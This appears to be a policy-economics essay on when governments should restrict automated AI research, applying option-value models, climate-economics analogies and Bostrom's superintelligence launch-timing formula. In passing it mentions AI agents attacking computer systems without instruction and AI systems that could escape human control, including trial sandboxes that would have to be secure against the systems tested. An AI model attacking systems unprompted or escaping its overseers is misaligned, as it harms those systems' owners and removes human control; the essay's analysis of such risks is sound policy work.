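1. If full automation turns out to be dangerous, people may be unable to reverse the harm.
2. They will know more about the danger if they wait.
3. A government that restricts automation now can permit it later without losing most of the benefits.
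4. The world is reasonably safe in the meantime.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the spread of AI in this way, with different sectors choosing how quickly to adopt a technology while society learns about its risks. It finds that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. The paper is about the use of AI across the economy, so its result supports caution about automated AI research only by analogy.

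The premise about learning is open to dispute. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed that faster adoption is generally favoured if regulators learn about harms from real-world use. In that case, a government that delays adoption loses some of the information it is waiting for.

Standing still is not always safe either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during the takeoff period, which begins with the Automated Coder. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff proceeds, and after about 16 months a further pause does more harm than good. By then the existing model is dangerous, so each month spent with it adds risk, and new safety knowledge can prevent little future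 danger because little remains. The option to wait is therefore worth most early, when governments have the least evidence of danger.

### Regulation with options built in

In a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat AI regulation as an investment that contains further options to delay, expand, revise or abandon a rule, so a government doesn't have to choose between regulating once and for all and waiting. They assume that the costs and benefits of AI regulation are very uncertain and that the potential harm is near-existential, so standard cost-benefit analysis works badly. Their approach requires the government to monitor the results and be willing to reopen its decisions. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution but keep their rules flexible.

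Cave and Gibson's *Primary and secondary legislation* (2023) explains how British law can provide this flexibility. Parliament passes an act that lets ministers make detailed rules later but doesn't require them to. In the paper's example, a policy introduced in one step has equal chances of gaining £100 million and losing £120 million, an expected loss of £10 million. The government can instead begin with a small first stage, which has a two-thirds chance of losing £10 million and a one-third chance of gaining £10 million. It continues only after a gain, and the next stage has a two-thirds chance of adding £90 million and a one-third chance of losing £110 million.

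Cave and Gibson calculate an expected gain of £5.56 million from the two-stage policy. This appears to be an arithmetical error, since their own figures give about £4.4 million, but with either number the policy is worth adopting in two stages, although it wasn't in one. Part of the improvement comes from their assumption that success in the first stage makes success in the second more likely. If the first stage revealed nothing about the second, splitting the policy would not help in this way.

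This argument weakens Rinehart's, because passing a law need not use up the option to wait. *Radical Optionality*, for example, proposes that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if they need to. But the argument also relies on governments being willing to abandon a rule that isn't working. Rules made this way are also easy to tighten without much scrutiny. According to Cave and Gibson, the House of Commons last blocked a set of ministerial rules in 1979.

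### Why the theory does not favour the status quo

People often take "wait for more information" as advice to leave things as they are, which is roughly right for wild land because the land stays wild until someone develops it. But automated AI research is already under way, so it continues while a government waits to regulate. To make companies wait to automate, the government has to regulate.

Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found that a firm generally has less reason to invest now if it can expand later, and more reason if it can reverse the investment later. A government choosing between permission and restriction therefore faces two factual questions. If it permits automation now, could it still restrict it effectively later? If it restricts automation now, could it still permit it later without a lasting loss? Rinehart's argument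 depends on a yes to the first question and a no to the second, while the case for waiting to automate depends on the opposite answers. If both answers are yes, neither choice limits the government's later options much, and it can compare the ordinary costs and benefits.

In the running example, either choice can be the irreversible investment, depending on which one the government can undo. The example originally assumed that the government could lift a restriction after a year but could not withdraw permission. If the government could instead withdraw permission and limit the harm to 10, permitting would be worth 78. If it also could never lift a restriction, restricting would bring no benefit even if automation proved safe, because the government could not act on the news. The restriction would then be the irreversible investment, and the relevant bad news would be that it had been unnecessary.

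Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, comes to a similar view by comparing the expected loss from wrongly blocking an AI system with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. A regulator should block the system at once if the loss from wrongly blocking it is relatively small, and allow it at once if that loss is relatively large. Waiting and monitoring is best only between these two extremes. If the available science cannot distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones at all, this middle range disappears and the regulator should avoid the mistake with the larger expected loss.

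*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. Pindyck notes that a firm has less reason to wait if its mineral lease is about to expire, or if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. A government could similarly lose its power to restrict automation if the systems became too capable to control, or lose its chance to lead in AI if a rival took the lead first.

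## When both waiting and acting are partly irreversible

A government may lose something permanently whether it restricts automated AI research or allows it to continue. Climate economists have studied a problem with the same structure since the early 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the air so long that today's emissions are close to permanent. But much of the equipment that cuts emissions has no other use, so a country that buys it can't get its money back if the gases turn out to be less harmful than it feared.

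Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that these two irreversibilities bias ordinary cost-benefit analysis in opposite directions. An analyst who ignores the sunk cost of a policy will adopt it too readily, and one who ignores the permanence of the damage from waiting will reject it too readily. Both errors are larger when uncertainty is greater and will shrink faster, so we can't determine from theory alone which is larger.

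These economists use "waiting" to mean postponing the policy while emissions continue. The AI equivalent is letting automation go ahead, and an early restriction corresponds to an early cut in emissions.

### How the climate models came out

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) describes a tension between emitting less today in case the damage proves severe and investing less in pollution control in case the equipment proves a waste. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which pollution never goes away. If none of the policy's cost is sunk, faster learning calls for lower initial emissions, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would have predicted. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can call for either higher or lower initial emissions. Kolstad then modelled greenhouse gases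 in a growing economy, and *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) reports no significant effect from their accumulation.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example that shows how closely balanced the cases for waiting and acting can be. A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years the annual harm per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The country can end its emissions for good at a sunk cost of $2 billion. With an interest rate of 4%, and with 2% of the pollutant decaying each year, the harm from future emissions has a present value of $2.5 billion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore favours ending them now, for a net gain of $0.5 billion.

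But the country can also wait ten years and end its emissions only if the harm has risen to $30. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs, because the country pays later and may never have to pay, but it adds $1.243 billion of expected harm from pollution. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million. If only 1% of the pollutant decays each year, the added harm rises to $1.492 billion and the country should act at once.

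Pindyck then widens the uncertainty, so that the harm per ton will move to either zero or $40. The advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, even though the average harm is unchanged and the worst outcome is worse. Even with the slower decay, it is $341 million. This is Bernanke's bad news principle again, though Pindyck suggests calling it a good news principle here. If the harm rises, the country ends its emissions whether or not it waited, so the benefit of waiting comes from the case where the harm falls and the country avoids spending $2 billion on a problem that has gone away.

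In the 1998 paper, the country keeps learning about the harm and can act at any time. Under cost-benefit analysis without uncertainty, it should end the emissions once the harm reaches $16 a ton. If the harm per ton has a volatility of 20%, it should wait until the harm reaches $32. With the slower decay, these figures fall to about $13 and $27, but uncertainty still doubles the threshold. In this model, a longer-lasting pollutant justifies earlier action only because each ton does more harm in total, which cost-benefit analysis without uncertainty already includes. If the country can instead tighten its policy in small steps, greater uncertainty makes the first cut smaller.

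*Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) also found a stronger effect from sunk capital, using a two-period model in which people may learn how harmful greenhouse gases are. Sunk investment in equipment reduced early spending on cutting emissions by more than the persistence of the gases raised it. Early spending was higher if a larger stock of gas made damage more likely.

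Narain and Fisher (1999) had earlier reached the opposite ranking in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, finding that the build-up of gases mattered more than sunk capital. They acknowledged that this was somewhat at odds with previous work. But nobody in that model can act on new information, because the only thing they can learn is that the catastrophe has happened. The 2003 result is therefore the better guide to the value of keeping options open.

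### When nobody would want to undo the act

Many economists had inferred from the irreversibility effect that the prospect of better information calls for larger cuts in emissions now. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of two mathematical conditions, published by Larry Epstein in 1980, that would each guarantee the effect. The effect may still hold in such a model, and Ulph and Ulph derived another condition that would guarantee it, but economists could no longer assume it. Times Higher Education reported Alastair Ulph's claim that increasing emissions might even be beneficial. *Regulation with Anticipated Learning about Environmental Damages* (Karp and Zhang, 2005) later found that expected learning significantly reduces the best initial cut in a model calibrated to global warming.

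Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, attribute the small effect of greenhouse gas permanence to how Kolstad and the Ulphs modeled it. In those models, people can stop emitting but can't remove gas from the air. This limit affects the decision only if people might later want to remove gas. Usually they would not, because even after bad news they would still want to emit something, though less than before. The limit does matter if they inherit so much gas that they want to reduce the stock drastically.

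Likewise, a country that can't resell its pollution controls has lost nothing if it keeps needing them, and Narain and Fisher remark that policymakers rarely have too much of such equipment. They also show that the effect on investment depends heavily on how "sunk" and "permanent" are defined. If "sunk" means that nobody can turn the equipment back into consumption, and "permanent" means that the gas hardly decays, then permanence raises long-run investment and sunkness doesn't change it. If "sunk" means that the equipment is long-lasting, and "permanent" means only that nobody can remove the gas, investment falls.

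Suppose, for example, that Pindyck's country could reverse its policy after ten years and recover part of the $2 billion cost. If the harm had fallen to $10 a ton, resuming emissions would still do $1.25 billion of damage, so the country would reverse the policy only if it could recover more than that. The right to recover half the cost would be worth nothing, because the country would never use it. The country would have to be able to recover about three quarters of the cost for immediate action to be better than waiting.

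An irreversible step therefore deserves extra caution only to the extent that someone might later regret it enough to undo it, despite the difficulty. In the running example, a permission that the government can't withdraw does no harm if automation proves safe. Similarly, a restriction that is hard to repeal does no harm if automation proves so dangerous that nobody wants to repeal it.

### A rule for two irreversibilities

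Failing to act can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, considered a lake that sewage is slowly filling with nutrients. If the authorities stop the pollution early, the trout recover after some years, though perhaps not fully, but if they stop it late, another species may have permanently replaced the trout. Fisher and Hanemann measured how much the prospect of learning strengthens the case for early control by taking what later information would be worth if the authorities had already controlled the pollution, and subtracting what it would be worth if they had not.

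The same subtraction works for automated AI research. In the running example, full automation has an 80% chance of being safe and worth 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and costing 300. A year's delay loses 5. Three more quantities describe what the government can learn and what it can undo:

- r, the detection chance, is the probability that people recognise a real danger in time to act on it (in the investment formula, r stood for the interest rate);
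- u, the recoverable share, is the fraction of the harm that people could still avert or reverse if automation had already begun when they recognised the danger;
- K, the expected permanent loss from delay, is the chance that a year's restriction causes a lasting loss, multiplied by the size of that loss.

Suppose there is one chance to detect the danger, nobody mistakes safe automation for dangerous automation, and r is the same whether or not automation has begun. The last assumption fails if people can learn about some dangers only by developing the systems.

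If the government permits automation now, the safe case contributes 0.8 × 100 = 80. The dangerous case has an expected harm of 0.2 × 300 = 60, but with probability r people detect the danger and avert a share u of the harm. Permitting now is therefore worth

80 − 60 × (1 − r × u) = 20 + 60 × r × u

If the government restricts automation for a year and people detect a danger, it keeps the restriction and avoids all the harm. If they detect nothing, it permits automation, and the full harm follows if the danger was real after all. In either case it has lost 5 and K. Restricting for a year is worth

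80 − 60 × (1 − r) − 5 − K = 15 + 60 × r − K

Comparing the two values gives the rule. The government should wait, by restricting automation for a year, if

60 × r × (1 − u) > 5 + K

The left side is Fisher and Hanemann's difference. News is worth 60 × r to a government that has restricted automation, but only 60 × r × u to one that has permitted it. With perfect detection, no recovery and no permanent loss from delay, the left side is 60 and the right side is 5, as in the original example.

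If people have an even chance of detecting the danger and a fifth of the harm would still be recoverable (u = 0.2), permitting now is worth 26 and restricting is worth 45 − K, so a restriction is justified if K is under 19. With the same chance of detection but 70% of the harm recoverable (u = 0.7), permitting is worth 41, and a restriction is justified only if K is under 4. A 10% chance of losing a technical lead worth 100 would make K equal to 10, which would justify a year's restriction if u were 0.2 but not if it were 0.7.

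The table gives the value of K below which restricting is better. "Never" means that permitting is better even if delay causes no permanent loss.

| Detection chance (r) | u = 0 | u = 0.2 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.7 | u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| 0.25 | 10 | 7 | 2.5 | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 25 | 19 | 10 | 4 | Never |
| 0.75 | 40 | 31 | 17.5 | 8.5 | Never |
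| 1 | 55 | 43 | 25 | 13 | 1 |

Detection and recovery affect the decision only through the product r × (1 − u). Someone who expects poor detection and almost no recovery (r = 0.3, u = 0.1) reaches the same decision as someone who expects excellent detection and fairly easy recovery (r = 0.9, u = 0.7), because the product is 0.27 in both cases. The two could disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree about the restriction.

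### Why irreversible harm is not enough

If r is zero, the left side of the rule is zero and the government should permit automation at once, even if none of the harm is recoverable, because a restriction from which it learns nothing only postpones the same risk. Narain and Fisher make the same point about their model, in which a catastrophe arrives without warning and ruins everything for ever. Waiting for news of the catastrophe has no option value because people can do nothing with the news when it comes. Someone who expects an AI disaster to come without warning therefore can't justify a temporary restriction by the hope of learning more. They need another reason, such as the hope that a year's safety research will make the systems less dangerous.

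Recovery also depends on detection. A high u doesn't help if nobody notices the danger, because nobody will then try to reverse anything. Better detection makes both choices safer, but it helps more if the government has waited, unless all the harm is recoverable.

Under the rule, the two risks do not generally cancel out when both choices risk a permanent loss, so the government cannot go back to ordinary cost-benefit analysis on that ground. Suppose that none of the harm from dangerous automation is recoverable, and that K is also 60, so that the expected permanent losses are the same size. Even perfect detection gives only 60 on the left against 65 on the right, and an even chance of detection gives 30 against 65. The restriction falls short because it incurs K whatever people learn, but prevents the harm only if they detect the danger. K may also be far smaller than 60, in which case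 the comparison can favor restriction.

K can change too, because a government that monitors its technical lead might lift the restriction before the loss becomes permanent. Suppose K would otherwise be 10, and the government has a 60% chance of noticing the problem in time to avoid half the loss. K then falls to 7. K is lower when a restriction is easy to lift, for the same reason that u is higher when a permission is easy to withdraw.

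The rule also helps to explain why sunk investment carried so much weight in the climate models. Gases accumulate slowly, so if the country in Pindyck's model waits ten years and gets bad news, it can still avert about 70% of the harm, in present value, that its emissions would otherwise have done. This recoverable share, u, is high, which favours going ahead. If automated AI research could escape control within months, its u might be close to zero, and the climate results would be a poor guide.

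### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies when permitting automation looks worthwhile on present evidence. At a 30% chance of danger, permitting it with no prospect of detection is worth −20, so the government should restrict it whenever K is under 15, even if it expects to learn nothing. People who think disaster is likely can therefore support restriction without appealing to option value.

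A real government would also face the decision again every year. In the case where r is 0.5 and u is 0.2, suppose a year passes and nobody detects a danger. This is some evidence of safety, and it lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 11%. By the same rule, the government should now renew the restriction only if K for the coming year is under about 8. After another quiet year the limit is about 2, and after a third, a renewal isn't worth even the 5 lost through delay. The case for a restriction therefore weakens with each year of searching that finds nothing, provided that the search could have detected a danger. If r was much lower than the government believed, the quiet years are only weak evidence of safety.

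Risk neutrality is another simplification. Risk aversion usually strengthens the case for a restriction, but a risk-averse government that feared domination by a foreign rival more than dangerous automation might lean against one.

The rule also assumes a single decision-maker, but several companies and countries are automating AI research. If there is an even chance that someone abroad will cause the same disaster whatever the government does, a restriction at home prevents only half as much expected harm. With r at 0.5 and u at 0.2, the left side of the rule falls from 24 to 12, and the highest acceptable K falls from 19 to 7. A rival may also raise K by taking the lead the government gives up.

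The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the government knows the probabilities. Pindyck could vary a pollutant's decay rate within a range that scientists had measured, but nobody has measured r, u or K for automated AI research. A government can still use the rule to find out how much it needs to know. If it puts K at 10, a restriction is justified when r × (1 − u) is above 0.25. If it knows only that r lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and u between 0 and 0.5, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and the rule gives no answer until better evidence narrows the range.

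## Learning by waiting and learning by doing

While a restriction lasts, a government learns by waiting, as researchers finish their studies of existing models and slow side effects become apparent. But some facts may emerge only if companies develop or deploy the technology further, and a restriction delays this learning by doing. If most of what a government needs to know comes from doing, it could give up a year of benefits for a one-year restriction and learn little.

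### When better information calls for caution

Economists first studied information that arrives by itself. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considered a person who makes a choice, receives news and then chooses again. One source of news is more informative than another if everyone would do at least as well with it, whatever decision they faced. Epstein asked how the first choice changes when the person expects a more informative source.

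In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how many acres of farmland, x, to leave unpaved for now. She can pave more later, but she can't turn a highway back into a farm. Let J(x, p) be the best expected value she can reach after choosing x, if the news then leads her to beliefs p. The answer depends on the marginal value of x, which is how much J rises with one more acre:

- if the marginal value is convex in p, better information raises the best x;
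- if it is concave, better information lowers the best x;
- if it is neither, the effect depends on the particular news.

More informative news spreads her possible later beliefs further apart without changing their average, and the average of a convex function rises when its inputs spread out. The value of an extra acre of farmland is convex in her beliefs, because she can keep the acre if the news favours farms and pave it at no loss if the news favours highways. So the more she expects to learn, the less she should pave now. Epstein also showed that when the choice is all or nothing, as in the running example, expecting better information never leads anyone to switch to the irreversible act, whatever their attitude to risk.

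Spending money is irreversible too, but the prospect of learning can favor spending either more or less now. Suppose a woman has $100 to live on for this year and next. She can store what she saves, or put it into a venture that will either double it or lose it all, with equal chances. If she will learn nothing about the venture before investing, she avoids it, because it only adds risk, and spends $50 each year. If she will find out how the venture ends before she has to invest, her savings have an even chance of doubling and can't shrink.

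Whether she now saves more depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. If it is 1/2, she spends $41 this year, because saving has become more rewarding. If it is 2, she spends $54, because she expects to be richer next year and has less need to save. If it is 1, the two effects cancel and she still spends $50. Epstein found the same threshold in a more general savings problem.

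Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to a good that people enjoy now but that may prove toxic, with damage that grows with the total amount they consume. Better science will let them manage the danger more efficiently, which is a reason to worry less and consume more today. But it also makes their later consumption depend on what the scientists find, and people facing a less predictable future tend to set something aside. This tendency is called prudence. In the cases the paper could settle, better information calls for less consumption now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a utility function v, that means

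−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

With constant relative risk aversion g and consumption c, the left side is (g + 1)/c and the right side is 2g/c, so the condition holds only if g is below 1. Estimates of g range from 0.1 to 100.

Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. When g is below 1, both reasons support lower early consumption. In the paper's numerical example, g is 1/2 and research can move the odds of severe toxicity from 50% to either 30% or 70%. The prospect of this research cuts early consumption from 10 units to fewer than 2, and most of the cut would happen even if people could remove the toxic stock later. When g is above 1, the two effects conflict, and better information can raise or lower early consumption. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis". For AI, this matters mainly when a government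 chooses between degrees of restriction, because Epstein's result still holds for all-or-nothing choices.

This holds, however, only when the information arrives regardless of the person's first choice. Recent models of AI differ mainly on whether it does.

### News that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it is. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. A sector using the new technology when disaster strikes has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage it then suffers grows with the technology's capability.

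Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. By Bayes' rule, a 20% initial probability that it is unsafe falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from a disaster, so the sectors with the least to lose should adopt first and the most dangerous ones last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year.

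If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here because a faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because its benefits lie further in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. The result depends on large damages, which in the example range from one to five times a sector's output. When damages are small, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

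Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that a year without a disaster is equally strong evidence of safety whether nobody uses the technology or everybody does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for some misuses, but if a disaster could come only from use, a country that adopted nothing would see no disaster however dangerous the technology was, and so would learn nothing from the absence of one. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, and suggest that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

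### News that comes from use

Gans makes the opposite assumption. In a two-period model, if a technology is harmful, the probability that the harm is discovered in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Nobody learns anything without adoption, while full adoption ensures that everybody knows by the second period whether the technology is harmful.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and does harm of 3 per period if the technology is harmful. Suppose also that people value the second period at 90% of the first. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt the technology in the first period under Gans's assumptions.

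| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | None | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | None | 100% | None |

With a 40% chance of harm, adopting for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2. But if adoption is reversible, it also gives a 60% chance of discovering that the technology is safe and collecting the benefit in the next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54 today. Adopting everywhere at once is therefore right even though the technology looks bad on present evidence, and remains so until the chance of harm reaches about 49%.

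If adoption is irreversible, whatever share of the economy has adopted must bear the harm. At 30%, the prospect of learning leads the planner to adopt in 59% of the economy instead of all of it. At 35%, it makes her more willing to adopt, because partial adoption is now worthwhile as an experiment. So irreversibility weakens the case for fast adoption but doesn't always remove it.

Gans mostly has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can suffer for a while, notice and respond to. In this model, "reversible" means that adoption can stop after the first period, but the harm from that period has already happened. If that harm could be a loss of control over AI, society might not get a second period in which to use what it learned.

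*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a middle course in which a regulator either approves an algorithm for immediate release or first sends it to a sandbox, a controlled trial, and then decides whether to release or withdraw it. This suits a product that is dangerous only after public release. Automated AI research takes place inside the company, so a trial would have to be secure against the systems being tested as well as closed to customers.

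### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Companies usually learn about their technology before regulators do, and they have reasons to keep developing it. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied what a regulator can do if she doesn't know what a company will learn or how fast. They found that a simple tax on development can fail very badly because of what they call weak optimism. As long as nothing goes wrong, the company grows slightly more confident, which is enough for it to continue even though society, with the same belief, would want to stop. This is most likely when the harm would come as a single disaster, since there are no small accidents to reduce the company's confidence. A hard quota on development prevents this failure.

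That model contains only learning by doing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In each period, a company chooses a level of technology, which it can raise but never lower. What people know depends on the level reached and on the date. The two kinds of learning can interact, because a side effect of a high level may become visible only after enough time, and it may change how people interpret what they saw at lower levels. The company wants to scale up more than society does, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it would collect an outsized share of the gains.

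The regulator's best rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period she sets a cap at the level she would choose if she ran development herself, and she revises it as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes and pays no tax.

The speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that no other rule does better when the company's private knowledge and preferences are as unfavourable as possible. The company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case she can't do better than running the development herself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees at least as much, because a company that goes up to the cap does what she would have done, and one that stays below it has seen something worrying enough to hold back a developer keener than society to proceed, so society would want it to hold back too.

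The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, at least when the number of possible technology levels is finite. A rule is time-consistent if, at every point, no other rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well in every case the regulator still considers possible and better in some. If she had promised to reward the company for developing up to the cap, she would want to cancel the reward once development was under way, because without it the company would stop sooner on bad news. A plain cap contains no such promise. A rule can also become time-inconsistent if the company speeds up or slows down to influence what the regulator does next, or if she loses her reason to enforce it as the technology advances.

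Time consistency only partly addresses the AI Futures Project's worry that a government planning to restrict AI later might change its mind. Under a time-consistent rule, a regulator whose goals haven't changed has no reason to abandon it, but a new administration may have different goals, and companies may lobby. The cap also matches what the regulator would choose based on what she knows, so she may set it badly if she doesn't know what the companies are doing.

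Amodei's proposed waiting period is loosely a speed limit. To make it adaptive, a regulator would have to lengthen the wait after worrying findings and shorten it after reassuring ones.

### Two detection chances

The rule for the running example used one detection chance, r, whether or not automation had begun. To separate the two kinds of learning, let r(wait) be the chance of recognising a real danger during a year's restriction, and r(do) the chance of recognising it once automation is under way. Permitting automation is then worth 20 + 60 × r(do) × u, where u is the recoverable share of the harm. Restricting it for a year is worth 15 + 60 × r(wait) − K, where K is the expected permanent loss from delay. The government should wait if

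60 × (r(wait) − u × r(do)) > 5 + K

Suppose a year spent studying existing models has a 10% chance of exposing a real danger, while automation itself has a 60% chance of exposing it in time to avert half the harm. The left side is then 60 × (0.1 − 0.3), or −12. Permitting automation is worth 38 and restricting it is worth at most 21, so the government should permit it even if delay causes no permanent loss.

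If none of the harm is recoverable, permitting is worth only 20. People are still six times as likely to recognise the danger by doing as by waiting, but they cannot undo the harm. The left side falls to 6, so the government should wait if K is below 1. The margin is narrow because people learn so little by waiting. If r(wait) were 0.4, a restriction would be justified for any K below 19 when none of the harm is recoverable, and for any K below 1 when half of it is.

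This rule is generous to learning by doing. It assumes that a government that restricts automation for a year gets no second chance to catch the danger after it lifts the restriction. If it does get one, with the same r(do) and u, the left side becomes

60 × r(wait) × (1 − u × r(do))

When half the harm is recoverable and r(wait) is 0.1, this equals 4.2. Proceeding is still better if K is zero, but by 0.8 instead of 17. A government could still learn most of the same things by doing if it started a year later, so being able to learn more by doing is not by itself a strong reason to hurry. It becomes one if the delay would prevent that learning or make it come too late to be useful.

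### What existing models can show

Researchers can answer some of the important questions by studying existing models. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models without needing a stronger model. Researchers can also investigate why OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being instructed to, and they don't need to build a more capable swarm to do it. If companies build the next generation in much the same way, faults found in current models may recur in it.

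Faster development also leaves evaluators less time to study each generation of models, about half as much if models improve twice as fast. Some harms take months to appear no matter how many people look for them, so a restriction could give evaluators time they would otherwise lose. A restriction need not stop all learning from use if companies can keep serving existing models to customers.

The best argument for learning by doing is that the decisive questions concern systems that don't exist yet. Studying a model that still needs human researchers can't reveal whether research would keep accelerating without them or run into a bottleneck. Studying a model too weak to escape human control also can't reveal how a stronger one would behave if it could escape. Gans notes that laboratory findings carry over to the real world only if the underlying process is stable. Full automation might change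 that process, since AI systems would make the choices about training and testing that people make now.

Experience since 2023 gives this argument some support. That year an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the call was premature, because stronger systems have not done significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Six months with GPT-4 would probably have taught people little about today's swarms of agents. But this evidence comes from steps that people could recover from, and it can't show that they could recover from the next one. The letter's signatories might also reply that a risk can be too high to take even if no harm follows.

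Learning by doing is therefore most useful in a middle range, where systems are strong enough to reveal a danger but too weak to do irreversible harm. If a danger appears only in systems that people can no longer control, r(do) may be close to 1 while u is close to zero, so the lesson is worthless. Nobody knows how wide the middle range is for automated AI research. If it is wide, companies can learn by taking small steps and studying each new model before using it to build the next. But a single generation might cross a narrow range, and evaluators would then have to find the warning signs in weaker models.

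The prospect of stronger models that are better to study isn't enough reason for a government to delay a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares pausing early in the takeoff period with pausing later, when safety research may be more productive. In its main scenario, the early pause is better even if that productivity triples over the period, because a later pause leaves the months before it unprotected. The later pause is better only if productivity triples and what people learned early would also have lost much of its value by the time they needed it.

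## Time to learn and time to make AI safer

A year's restriction can give a government time to learn how dangerous AI is. It can also give researchers time to make AI safer, for example by finding better ways to train models to do what people intend. Safer AI is worth having even if nobody learns anything new about the danger, so this benefit isn't part of quasi-option value. People who want to "buy time" often want it for both purposes.

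In the running example, full automation has an expected harm of 60, and permitting it now is worth 20. Suppose the government will learn nothing during a year's restriction, but safety research will cut the expected harm by 30%, to 42. Waiting is then worth 80 − 42 − 5 = 33, so the government should wait even though the quasi-option value is zero. If delay causes no permanent loss, cutting the expected harm by more than about 8% is enough to justify waiting.

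The two benefits partly overlap. If the government also has an even chance of detecting a real danger during the year, waiting is worth 80 − 0.5 × 42 − 5, or 54. Detection alone would make it worth 45, so the safety work adds 9, compared with 18 without detection. It adds less because in half of the dangerous cases the government would keep the restriction anyway and would not need the extra protection.

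### How long to wait

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a rule for when to launch a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it as a trade-off between two risks. While humanity waits, it faces a background hazard, which is the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, will destroy it. When it launches, it takes a one-off risk that the system is unsafe, and safety research reduces that risk over time. Humanity should wait as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the background hazard. For example, if another year would raise that chance from 80% to 82%, a proportional increase of 2.5%, humanity should wait unless the hazard is roughly 2.5% a year or more.

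If the launch risk falls at a steady rate s and the background hazard is m, a planner following the rule launches once the risk is down to m/(m + s). With a hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, that is about 1%. The planner knows from the start how fast the risk will fall, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on learning anything.

Bostrom asks the same question on behalf of people alive today, who will die of something else if they wait long enough. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

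(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. However, the threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

A patient can also put off surgery until the surgeons improve. Let p be the launch risk today, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), and m₁ the rate after a safe launch (1/1,400). Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

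t = (1/s) × ln[p × (m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The table gives the best delay in years for several cases.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 |
| 2% | None | None | 19.7 |
| 5% | None | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
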